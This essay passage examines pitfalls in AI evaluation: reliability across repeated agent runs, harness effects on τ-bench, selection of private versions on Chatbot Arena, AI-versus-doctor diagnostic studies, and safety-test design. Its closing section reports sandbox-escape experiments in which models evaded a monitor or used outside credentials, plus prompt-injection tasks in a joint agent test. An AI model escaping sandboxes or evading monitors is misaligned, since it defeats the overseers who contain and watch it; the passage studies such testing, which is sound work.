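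| | One attempt | All attempts | All attempts, if tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 61.2% | under 25% (8 attempts) | 2.0% |
| LOGIGEN-32B | 81.6% | 56.1% (4 attempts) | 44.3% |
| Sonnet | 19.3% | 13.8% (5 attempts) | 0.03% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% (20 attempts) | 0.03% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% (20 attempts) | under 0.01% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% (20 attempts) | under 0.01% |

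The rows come from different benchmarks with different numbers of attempts, so only the last three can be compared with each other. Opus 5 leads Kimi K3 by 9 points on a single attempt, and by 30 points when the agent must succeed on all 20 attempts. A company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised would learn much more from the 30-point gap.

Qwen passed 89.35% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, while Opus 5 scored 66.5% on a single attempt. Comparing these two figures would wrongly suggest that Qwen is better, because Qwen is well behind when both models are scored on the same metric. Reports of such scores need to include the name of the metric and the value of k, the number of attempts.

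Sonnet passed 24 of the 87 tasks at least once but only 12 of them every time. It passed the other 12 in two of five runs on average. A single run would include some of those lucky passes, with no way to tell them from the dependable ones.

An unreliable result can have an ordinary cause. On one ComtradeBench task, GPT-4o began all 30 of its runs by asking for page 0 of the records, although the numbering started at 1. In 14 runs it eventually tried page 1 and solved the task, but in the other 16 it kept repeating the rejected request and then submitted no records.

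Rabanser and colleagues tested whether newer models are more consistent. They ran 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task of τ-bench's cleaned airline set and of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. They scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs the agent passes. The score is 1 if the agent always passes or always fails, and 0 if it passes half the time. Consistency was still low, even though the testers turned off deliberate randomness wherever they could. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

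Pass^k has its own weaknesses as a headline figure. A single customer cares about the chance of success on one attempt, which the ordinary score measures. The choice of k is also arbitrary, and an agent with any chance of failing a task will score badly on it if k is large enough. An agent with a 99% chance of completing a task would do so 20 times in a row only 82% of the time, and 100 times in a row only 37% of the time. Repetition also doesn't fix a faulty test. The do-nothing agent scores 38% on the airline tasks by either metric, for any k, because it gets the same result on every attempt.

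### Fifteen tasks, four harnesses and one rerun

τ-bench comes with four harnesses. The tool-calling harness uses the model's built-in format for requesting tools, and the few-shot harness adds worked examples. In the act harness the model writes each action as text, and in the react harness it writes out its reasoning first. In September 2026 Zhang, Motaali and colleagues reported how three models did in each of them on the same 15 shop tasks, with one attempt per task. Claude Haiku 4.5 played the customer throughout, even when it was also the agent.

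| Tasks passed out of 15 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Few-shot | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Act | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| React | 8 | 7 | 6 |

GPT-4o scored 0.667 with the tool-calling harness but only 0.400 with react. It tied with Sonnet in the act harness and came last in react, so the ranking also depended on the harness.

But the researchers repeated one of the twelve combinations without changing anything. Sonnet in the tool-calling harness passed 11 tasks the first time and 13 the second, which raised its score from 0.733 to 0.867. This increase is half as large as the biggest effect of changing the harness. A developer who ran the test twice and published the better result would have gained 13 percentage points by luck.

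The few-shot results need extra caution because the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's team discarded the few-shot customer-service harness. The examples that overlapped with the test were from the airline set, so they don't directly affect these shop tasks. GPT-4o's drop of 0.267 doesn't involve the few-shot harness.

Each of the 15 tasks is worth 6.7 points. GPT-4o did better with tool-calling on six tasks and with react on two. This 27-point gap has a margin of error of about 34 points either way, so it could easily be chance. The differences for the two Claude models were not statistically significant either.

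The best evidence in the table is that react came last for all three models. If the harnesses were equally good, the same one would come last three times only about 6% of the time. Even that is only a lead to follow up, especially since Yao and colleagues found in 2024 that writing out the reasoning helped.

This sample can show that a harness might matter a great deal on τ-bench, and that one run of 15 tasks is too noisy to rank models that are close together, but it can't show how large the harness effect is. Running all 115 shop tasks would shrink the margin of error on GPT-4o's gap to about 12 points, small enough to confirm a 27-point difference.

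## Chatbot Arena: choosing which version to enter

Besides rerunning a test, a developer can enter many versions of a model and publish only the best score. Chatbot Arena is the best-known public ranking of chatbots. Researchers counted 27 private versions that Meta was apparently testing there shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, opened in April 2023. A visitor types any request, and two anonymous models answer side by side. The visitor votes for one answer, calls a tie or says that both are bad, and only then sees the models' names. On November 22, 2026, Arena's text leaderboard ranked 427 models using 9.24 million votes.

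### From votes to ratings

A simple count of wins would favor models that happened to meet weak opponents. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe how the site avoids this with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength, ξ. The probability that chatbot A beats chatbot B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A)).

The site finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, then rescales them so that a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, as in chess. In terms of the published ratings, R, the formula becomes

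P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

In November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 1,520. The 7-point gap means Carbon should win 51% of the votes between them. Carbon should win 78% of the votes against Granite 4.1 8B, a small model with 1,305 points.

The rating therefore adjusts for the strength of a model's opponents, much as reweighting adjusted for the mix of kidney stones. A model that wins 75% of its votes against opponents rated 1,300 gets a rating of about 1,491, while one that wins only half against opponents rated 1,500 gets 1,500.

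A rating doesn't show whether either answer was good, however. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied votes on models that stayed the same from May 2023 to August 2024. In the 14 pairs of models that were often compared in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. Users had become harder to please but still agreed on which model was better, so the ranking stayed the same.

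### What the rating leaves out

The formula does not account for what users asked. Models that compete in the same months face much the same mix of requests, because the site decides which models answer. But an average over that mix may not suit a particular reader. Gemini 4 Carbon leads by 1 point instead of 7 on Arena's separate board for software and IT, which uses about a third of the votes.

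The mix of requests also changes over time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of non-English requests rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A retired model keeps a rating based on the older mix. The site had almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking.

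Users also vote on style. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, corrected for this by adding terms for length, headings, bold text and lists. With length alone, the formula becomes

log-odds that A beats B = (ξ_A − ξ_B) + γ · (length_A − length_B)/(length_A + length_B).

If longer answers tend to win, γ is positive, and a model's ξ no longer includes credit for length. Length mattered far more than formatting. After the correction, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The correction may go too far, because a longer answer sometimes wins by explaining more.

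### Two models called Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's launch announcement for Llama 4 Maverick, reproduced in Willison's *Llama 4*, advertised a "best-in-class performance to cost ratio with an experimental chat version" that scored 1417 on the Arena, putting it in second place. But Meta released a different version for public download.

The Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the model's answers in these battles were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The Arena then tested the released version. It came 32nd, as a post quoted in Techedt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* pointed out. AiNews reported that it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

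Meta said it experimented with many versions and this one was optimized for chat. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the Arena replied that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made the customization clearer. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the rules didn't specifically forbid entering a customized model.

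Meta had disclosed that the score came from an experimental chat version, but it used the score to advertise a different model. Readers needed to know which model the users had voted on. Correcting the score for difficulty could not have fixed the problem, because neither the tasks nor the test conditions caused it.

The experimental version's style probably helped it. Arena's *Sentiment Control* reports that this version dropped in the ranking after a correction for formatting, emojis and tone. Across the site, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time.

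### Private tests and unequal data

Later that month, Singh and colleagues published their audit of the Arena. Several of them worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this interest. From January to March 2025, they collected battles from the site and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 private versions to Meta and 10 to Google, but found none from academic labs. They also attributed 16 versions on the image leaderboard to Meta, bringing its total to 43. These counts are approximate, since a model can name the wrong maker.

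Private testing was common. Arena (2025) itself counted more than 300 pre-release evaluations by April of that year. Companies could see the private scores and choose what to release, and readers never learned how many versions were not chosen.

To find out how much a company could gain, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model that had both done well in Cohere's internal tests. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them. The 38-point difference only just exceeds its margin of error of about 34 points, so luck may account for part of it.

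Access to the Arena's data was also unequal. OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. Recent data could help a company prepare, because 7.3% of the requests from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January.

The team trained three copies of a model with different amounts of Arena data. They compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the copy with 30% Arena data won 42.7%, and the copy with 70% won 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell slightly, so the gain was specific to Arena-style requests.

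Singh and colleagues call this estimate conservative because large companies have more data. But their baseline used no Arena data, even though the site had publicly released 1.5 million prompts. The experiment therefore shows that Arena data helps, but not how much private access adds to the public data.

### Why the best of 27 looks better than it is

Suppose a company enters 27 equally good versions. Each measured rating is the true rating plus a random error, and the errors follow a bell curve with the same standard error for every version. Any one version has a 2.3% chance of being rated more than two standard errors too high, but the chance that this happens to at least one of the 27 is 46%. On average, the highest measured rating is 2.0 standard errors above the truth.

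The size of this bias in points depends on the number of votes. In December 2025, LMArena's *Text Arena* listed a margin of ±21 points for a model with 1,111 votes, close to the site's minimum of 1,000. 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on a Chinese news site, lists a margin of ±5 for a model with 27,189 votes. If these are 95% margins, the standard errors are about 10.7 and 2.6 points.

| Equal versions tried | Bias in standard errors | Bias with 1,111 votes each | Bias with 27,189 votes each |
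|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 1 point |
| 10 | 1.54 | 16 points | 4 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 21 points | 5 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 24 points | 6 points |

A bias of 21 points matters near the top, where only 20 points separated first place from fifth in November 2026.

If a company reports a rating of 1,450 with a standard error of 10.7 and says it tried 27 versions, a reader can subtract 21 points and expect the true rating to be about 1,429. If the company tried only one version, the reader doesn't need to subtract anything. Without the number of versions, the reader can't tell how much to subtract.

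The amount subtracted is the most that luck should add on average. Luck adds less when the versions really differ, because the winner is then more likely to be the best one. If their true ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points, the bias from choosing the highest scorer of 27 would be about 10 points instead of 21. Publishing all 27 scores would let readers estimate that spread and correct for the bias more accurately.

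New votes also reduce the bias, because the company didn't use them to choose the winner. Once there are as many new votes as old ones, a 21-point bias falls to about 10. But the rating is most inflated at launch, when the company announces it.

### How well the Arena answered

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rightly disputed the claim that private testing could add 100 points. That figure came from a simulation, and its size depended on how much variation the researchers assumed. Singh and colleagues give a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions and, elsewhere, about 50 points for 20 versions, which can't both follow from the same assumptions. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The calculation above gives about 15, so luck alone probably adds roughly that much.

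The Arena also pointed out that the scores of the two identical models were within the margin of error. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that can pick the higher score benefits from this kind of error.

On unequal data, the Arena replied that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard's data, not 8.8%. The lower figure leaves out models such as Llama, whose weights are public but which aren't fully open-source. Including them brings the audit's figure to 38.6%, close to the Arena's. The Arena also said it showed the best models more often to improve users' experience. This explains why large companies received more data but doesn't remove their advantage.

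The reply was right that ArenaHard, which uses an AI judge, is different from the Arena. Singh and colleagues note a 98.6% correlation between the two rankings. However, that agreement may not hold for a model trained on Arena-style requests, and the actual gain in Arena votes remains unknown.

The Arena said its policy wasn't secret, because it had published its rules on pre-release testing in March 2024 and any company could use them. But it also promised to state explicitly that everyone may test multiple versions. The published rules hadn't spelled this out, so smaller labs could easily have missed it.

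The reply's best argument was that helping companies find their strongest model is good. If a company releases the version that won, users benefit from any real improvement. But the reply didn't dispute the count of 27 or agree to publish the scores of rejected versions.

### The rules in 2026

The Arena has dealt with the Llama 4 problem. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, the leaderboard lists only models that the public can use or will soon be able to use. A company that wants a score before the public release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model the Arena tested. If the two differ, the Arena removes the model until it can retest the model.

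Readers can also see more of the context. Style correction is now the default, as LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* notes, and many entries give the model's reasoning effort. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a July 2025 reweighting that stops frequently shown models from dominating the calculation. In May 2026 the Arena began counting votes from battles that interrupt ordinary chats, correcting for bias toward the answer on the left and toward models from the company whose model wrote the earlier replies.

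Chatbot Arena ranks models separately on harder requests. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) explains that a request counts as hard if it meets several criteria, such as complexity and the need for specialist knowledge. These criteria are based on the request's features rather than how often models fail on it. The hard category covers about a third of requests. In November 2025, the Arena added an expert category for the toughest 5.5% of requests, along with eight leaderboards for occupational fields.

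The Arena has done less about selection. Since September 2025 it has marked a model's score "preliminary" if the model was in private testing before release, and it keeps that label until the model receives enough new votes. It also publishes a list of retired models. But companies may still test multiple private versions, with no stated limit, and withdraw them.

The Arena now has a financial reason to keep private testing attractive. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue. This doesn't show that paying customers get better ratings. But the rules still don't require anyone to publish how many versions were tried, even though the Arena could easily count them because it gives each anonymous model its own label.

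## AI against doctors: what the human side was allowed to use

A company that compares its AI with people also chooses the people and sets the conditions they work under. In summer 2025, Microsoft announced that its diagnostic system solved about 85% of more than 300 difficult medical cases, while doctors solved about 20%. Fortune (2025) reported, in effect, that the system was "four times as accurate" as physicians. In October 2026, a new version of the study appeared in the journal *Science*, and Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, called the system "more than twice as accurate". The AI's score had hardly changed, but the doctors' score had nearly doubled in a test that let them look things up.

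### A consultation with a case file

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 consecutive cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, dated 2017 to 2025, into text consultations. The journal publishes difficult cases to teach doctors how to reason about them. In each consultation, the doctor or AI first sees two or three sentences about the patient, and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis.

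A language model has the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked. If someone orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, the model invents a result that fits the rest of the case, because "not available" would hint that the test wasn't relevant to the diagnosis. Physicians reviewed 508 of these replies and flagged eight as potentially problematic, but found none that gave away the diagnosis.

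A second language model graded each final diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the published one. A score of 4 or 5 counted as correct and meant that the patient's treatment would have been largely the same. Microsoft's own physicians regraded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the model's grades on only five, four of which they thought were too strict.

Each consultation also had a price. A visit cost $300, and the tests cost what a large American health system charged in 2023.

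Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, is a harness in which one model plays five doctors. One ranks the likely diseases, one picks tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches the costs and one checks the others' work. The most accurate version runs several of these panels on the same case and has a further panel choose the final answer. All the MAI-DxO scores here used OpenAI's o3:

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
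|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, low-cost version | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO, no budget limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The harness added at most 7 points to o3's score, so most of the lead over the doctors came from the model. The harness mainly saved money for o3, since the low-cost version matched o3's accuracy for less than a third of the price.

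The doctors practiced in the US or the UK and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They made 764 diagnoses, all on the 56 newest cases, whereas the AI scores cover all 304 cases. Comparing the two sets of scores slightly understates the AI systems' lead, because they tended to do better on the newest cases. The best doctor scored 41%, which was below GPT-4o's score.

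### Which way each condition pushed

Microsoft told the doctors not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. Nori et al. had good reason to do this, because the published cases are online, where a search could have turned up the answer, and some search engines show summaries written by AI. But the ban widened the gap, because the doctors couldn't look anything up while the model could still use what it had learned from a great deal of medical writing during training. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) criticized the study on these grounds in *AI vs doctors*, and Nori et al. acknowledge that doctors normally consult textbooks and colleagues.

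Using generalists also widened the gap. A primary care doctor who suspects an unusual cancer normally refers the patient to an oncologist, who orders the tests to confirm it or rule it out. Here the generalists had to make the diagnosis alone. Specialists would presumably have done better on cases in their own field, but no single specialist could cover all the cases. The paper leaves open whether AI should be compared with one physician or with a hospital-like team. The choice matters a lot, as it did on ARC-AGI-3, where the human score was 100% or 48% depending on which people were included.

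The selection of cases favors the AI in a subtler way. The journal picks cases that are hard and instructive for doctors, and these aren't necessarily hard for a language model. Suppose doctors and an AI each solve 70% of all cases but fail on unrelated ones. If a journal publishes only cases that doctors fail, the doctors will score zero on them and the AI will still score 70%. Real selection is much less extreme, and some of the diagnoses were as common as Covid-19 pneumonia, but it still lowers doctors' scores relative to the AI's.

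None of the patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure false alarms and don't know whether the AI's advantage extends to everyday complaints. A system that suspected a rare disease in every patient would do much worse in an ordinary clinic than on this test.

The doctors also worked by text, without seeing or touching a patient, which probably hurt their performance more than a language model's. They had no time limit, but Microsoft asked them to complete as many cases as possible, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. Some might have done better with an hour per case and responsibility for a real patient.

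A few other differences mattered little. The AI could ask for several things at once, while the doctors made one request at a time. When MAI-DxO was limited to one request at a time on the 56 newest cases, its accuracy stayed at 83.9%. The models might have seen some of the older cases in training, but they did at least as well on the newest ones, most of which came out after their training data ended. Spending on tests can't explain the gap either, because the low-cost version spent less than the doctors.

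Nearly every condition that mattered favored the AI, so "four times as accurate" is a poor guide to how AI compares with doctors at work. Nori and colleagues call their human result only a "first-order approximation". The AI's lead may still be real, because a 66-point gap could shrink a lot without disappearing.

### Reference books and emergency patients

The 2026 version of the study made two of those corrections. ICT&amp;health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO solved 83.2% of the journal cases, against 36.1% for generalists who could consult reference materials, so the AI still led by 47 points. If these doctors were otherwise similar to the first group, the materials raised their score by about 16 points.

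The researchers also added 325 records of emergency department admissions, which are closer to ordinary medicine than the journal's cases. The AI solved 80.3% of them and the doctors 46.8%. The AI's score was about the same as on the journal's cases, while the doctors' score was 11 percentage points higher. This would fit with the journal's cases being hard mainly for people, though the doctors may also have worked under different conditions on the two sets.

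One journal case shows how the harness can help. The patient kept falling, bruised easily, and had bleeding gums and missing teeth. According to 凤凰网, GPT-5 on its own investigated nerve problems and never found the cause. The MAI-DxO harness connected the symptoms with an earlier stomach operation and a diet with little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

In April 2026, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center published a study of real emergency room visits. The blinded study compared OpenAI's o1, an older model than o3, with two attending physicians (Ticong, *OpenAI's o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*, 2026). The team graded diagnoses at three moments, from the patient's arrival to admission (Michigan Public, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026). The model was right or nearly right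 in 67% of cases and the physicians in 55% (Semafor, *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses*, 2026).

| Cases | AI | Doctors | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal cases, doctors without outside sources | 85.5% | 19.9% | 65.6 points |
| Journal cases, doctors with reference materials | 83.2% | 36.1% | 47.1 points |
| Emergency admissions, Microsoft's study | 80.3% | 46.8% | 33.5 points |
| Emergency room visits, o1 | 67% | 55% | 12 points |

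The AI led every time, but its lead varied more than fivefold. That variation can't be attributed to the conditions alone, because the models and the grading also changed. The last row also depends on just two physicians, and another pair might have scored noticeably higher or lower.

All four comparisons used written cases. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) instead tested a chatbot called AMIE on 100 adults with urgent care appointments. Each patient described their problem to AMIE up to five days before the appointment, and could then discuss its suggested diagnoses with the doctor. Human supervisors watched every chat live and never had to stop one, and patients reported high satisfaction. This is better evidence about safety in use than any score on old cases. But every patient used the chatbot, so the study can't show whether they fared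 better than they would have without it. The doctor also met the patient in person after the chat, so the doctor had information that AMIE lacked. Microsoft plans its own test with real patients at an American medical center.

Some researchers still don't let doctors consult reference materials. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), a study of primary care, o3 played the patients, and the physicians had to work alone using only the conversation. This gives every doctor the same conditions, but they differ from those of normal practice.

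### A different medal for the same students

The mathematician Terence Tao made the general argument in July 2025, on the weekend when OpenAI announced a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Google DeepMind announced the same score the following Monday. Students at the Olympiad get two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each, and may use only pen and paper. In a thread reproduced by Mowshowitz in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, Tao imagined a team leader who changes these rules. The leader might give the students several days per problem, rewrite the questions in a more convenient form, or let them use textbooks and the internet. The students might work together while the leader steers them away from dead ends, or they might work separately and the leader submits only the best solution. If nobody finds a good solution, the team quietly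 withdraws.

The students still write every solution themselves. Yet Tao thinks a team that might not reliably win bronze under the normal rules could reliably win gold under some of these altered rules.

Choosing the best of several submissions can greatly raise a score by itself. Suppose a student has a 30% chance of solving each of the six problems. Gold in 2025 took five complete solutions, so this student would win it about 1% of the time. If six such students work separately and submit the best solution to each problem, and their successes are independent, the chance that at least one of them solves a given problem is 1 − 0.7⁶ = 88%, and the team wins gold 85% of the time. Real students would gain less because they tend to get stuck on the same problems; in 2025, only six of the 630 contestants fully solved the last one.

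Some AI entries did have such help. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, point out that DeepMind's 2024 system, which reached a silver-medal score, ran past the time limit and needed people to prepare the questions. The 2025 system kept to the students' time limit, but DeepMind said that the system explored several solutions in parallel and had received general hints on Olympiad problems. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's model worked for two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet. Those conditions seem the same as the students', but the description leaves out how many attempts ran in parallel. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, the mathematician Emily Riehl compared picking the best of several AI solutions to letting students do the same. She also quoted the Olympiad's president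 as saying that the Olympiad could not validate the companies' methods or the computing power they used.

Mowshowitz accepted Tao's points but thought they mattered mainly for comparing models. An AI can work in parallel in real life too, so he saw no reason to forbid it in a test. Nearly all high school students would still score zero even with almost every one of these advantages.

He's right that generous rules can't turn just anyone into a medalist, and the medical results fit this view. MAI-DxO's several-panel version uses the trick of submitting the best solution, and it scored only 3.6 points higher than the single panel. But conditions can easily decide a close contest, and a 12-point lead over two physicians is much smaller than a 66-point lead over 21.

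### What can be equal at once

A fair comparison would give people and machines the same time, money, information and tools, but making one of these equal tends to make another unequal.

Giving both sides twelve minutes favors the program, which can read a textbook in seconds. Tao compares this to a machine that speeds up time so that students live through months during a single exam. Giving both sides the same amount of money would also favor the program. Running the model cost Microsoft about 15 cents per case, so the study's $300 charge for a visit would pay for 2,000 runs.

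A doctor and an AI can read the same patient file, but the doctor then loses what the patient's face, voice and body would have revealed. If the doctor examines the patient instead, the AI has less information than the doctor.

Tools may be the hardest condition to set fairly. A doctor with full internet access might find the published answer or ask a chatbot, and the test would then partly measure the chatbot. Without internet access, only the AI has the medical literature to draw on. A tester could give both sides the same library with the test cases removed, but doctors would need more time than the AI to read it.

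The tester has to choose which inequality to accept based on what the result is for. A hospital thinking of buying MAI-DxO should compare how its doctors perform as usual, with access to colleagues and reference books, against how the same doctors perform when they also use the system. Nori and colleagues also mention clinicians in remote places with few resources. The 2025 comparison is less artificial for a generalist there, who may have no specialist to call, than for a doctor in a large hospital, though even a remote clinic probably has a medical textbook.

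## Safety tests: when a weak agent looks like a safe one

In a safety test, a low number is good news. Testers give a model the chance to do something harmful, such as leaking private data, and report how often it does. But an agent can get a low rate because it declines to do harm, or because it tries and isn't skilled enough to finish, much as τ-bench's grader couldn't tell a refusal from silence. The rate is a product of two factors:

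P(harm) = P(tries) × P(succeeds if it tries)

The first factor describes the agent's willingness and the second its ability, both under the conditions of the test. Here are two hypothetical agents:

| | Tries | Succeeds if it tries | Harm rate | Harm rate with 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agent | 60% | 20% | 12% | 54% |
| Capable agent | 20% | 90% | 18% | 18% |

The weak agent is three times as willing to do harm as the other agent, but it looks safer if we compare only their harm rates. If an upgrade gave it the other agent's skill without changing its willingness, it would do harm in 54% of runs.

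The harm rate correctly indicates that someone who uses one of these agents tomorrow, under the same conditions, can expect less harm from the weak one. But it misleads readers who use it to predict how a stronger version will behave, or how the same version will behave in a better harness. Even the 54% is a guess, because an agent that gets better at a task may also become more willing to try it.

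### Counting refusals separately

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) is about whether a monitoring program can catch a misbehaving agent. In one experiment, reported by 凤凰网, researchers told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. The monitor had access to the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped undetected in 45% of attempts. Earlier models did so in less than 15%.

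Mythos 5.2 also refused in 64% of its runs, and AISI left those runs out of the 45%. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in 0.36 × 45% = 16% of all runs there. An older model that never refused and escaped in 14% of its runs would have almost the same overall rate, even though Mythos 5.2 refused most of the time and escaped about three times as often when it tried.

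AISI was right to leave out the refusals, since it wanted to know whether a monitor would catch a model that does try to escape. But the researchers had told the model to escape, so the 64% refusal rate shows only how often it turned down that instruction, not how often it would leave a sandbox without being told to.

### An international test of agents

In January 2026, government AI safety institutes and similar offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, the UK and the European Commission published a joint test of agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) doesn't name the models, because the aim was to learn how to test agents rather than to rank them. Singapore led the work on data leaks and fraud, and the UK led the work on cybersecurity.

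The tests of leaks and fraud had 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Two models acted as agents. Model A was the larger one and had private weights, while Model B had public weights. The agents' tools only simulated their actions, so nobody was harmed. People labelled each run as a pass or a fail, and two other models judged the same runs.

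What counted as a pass depended on the kind of task:

- When the user asked for something harmful, the agent passed only by refusing.
- When the user asked for something harmless but a file or web page contained a malicious instruction, the agent passed if the instruction had no effect. It failed if it refused the user's request.
- When the request was harmless but unclear or risky, the agent passed by doing the job safely or by asking for clarification.

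Model A passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% across the languages. Model B passed 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. Each model did each task once per language, so a pass rate near 46% has a margin of error of about 8 points.

These rates are hard to interpret as measures of safety. If half the tasks were harmful requests, an agent that refused everything would be useless but would still score 50%, which is higher than Model A's average.

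A lack of skill can raise or lower the score. On the unclear requests, an agent failed whether it leaked a password or just couldn't get a tool to work. On the tasks with a malicious instruction, agents sometimes copied the instruction as ordinary text instead of treating it as a command. That kept the data safe, but may only mean the trap was unrealistic. Agents also failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks in English, so Model B's score of 23% doesn't mean that it behaved dangerously 77% of the time.

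Pass rates in an earlier joint exercise, which tested conversation rather than agents, had reached about 99%. Seah and colleagues think the drop may mean that agents have greater safety problems, though they note that the models and topics also differed. Technical failures probably also explain part of the drop, since a chatbot that only answers questions has no tools that can fail.

The judges were another source of error. One disagreed with the human labels on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. They were usually more lenient than people. In some runs, an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. People marked these runs as fails, but some judges marked them as passes. Testers who report how often an agent "tries" need to say whether they count such runs.

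Seah and colleagues conclude that pass rates for each kind of scenario can be more meaningful than a single global rate, and that finer metrics help separate safety failures from technical ones. The French team proposed one such metric, the share of harmful requests that the agent carries out completely. This share is the product in the formula, so it still needs to be reported with the refusal rate. The Korean team found that larger models mostly passed more often than smaller ones, but one large model did worse on fraud than its smaller version. One possible explanation they give is that size affects an agent's ability to act and its tendency to refuse in different ways.

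The cybersecurity tests measured ability by having two more models, E and F, attempt security puzzles ten times each on two benchmarks. Model E solved 67.5% on Intercode but only 10.5% on Cybench. The choice of benchmark affected success more than anything else the teams varied, including the prompt and the tools. Whether an agent succeeds when it tries therefore depends on both the agent and the target.

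Faults in the test could also make these models look less capable, and so less dangerous, than they were. A search for error messages found signs of a problem with the test computer in 40% of Model F's failed runs on Intercode and 13% of Model E's. One puzzle gave the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A low success rate can also include runs in which the agent gave up, which Model F did in about 40% of its failed runs and Model E rarely did.

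### From 39% to 3.1%

Anthropic's November 2026 results for Mythos 5.2 show a large improvement on an earlier model, Mythos 5. The company placed its models in deliberately weakened sandboxes and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of more than 1,800 scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026).

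Lower capability is unlikely to explain why Mythos 5.2 broke out of its sandbox less often. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes a Mozilla engineer who said that the model roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1 at finding security flaws in Firefox. The test also used a deliberately weak sandbox, which takes less skill to leave than a strong one. The model must therefore have been mostly less willing to leave, at least under the conditions of the test.

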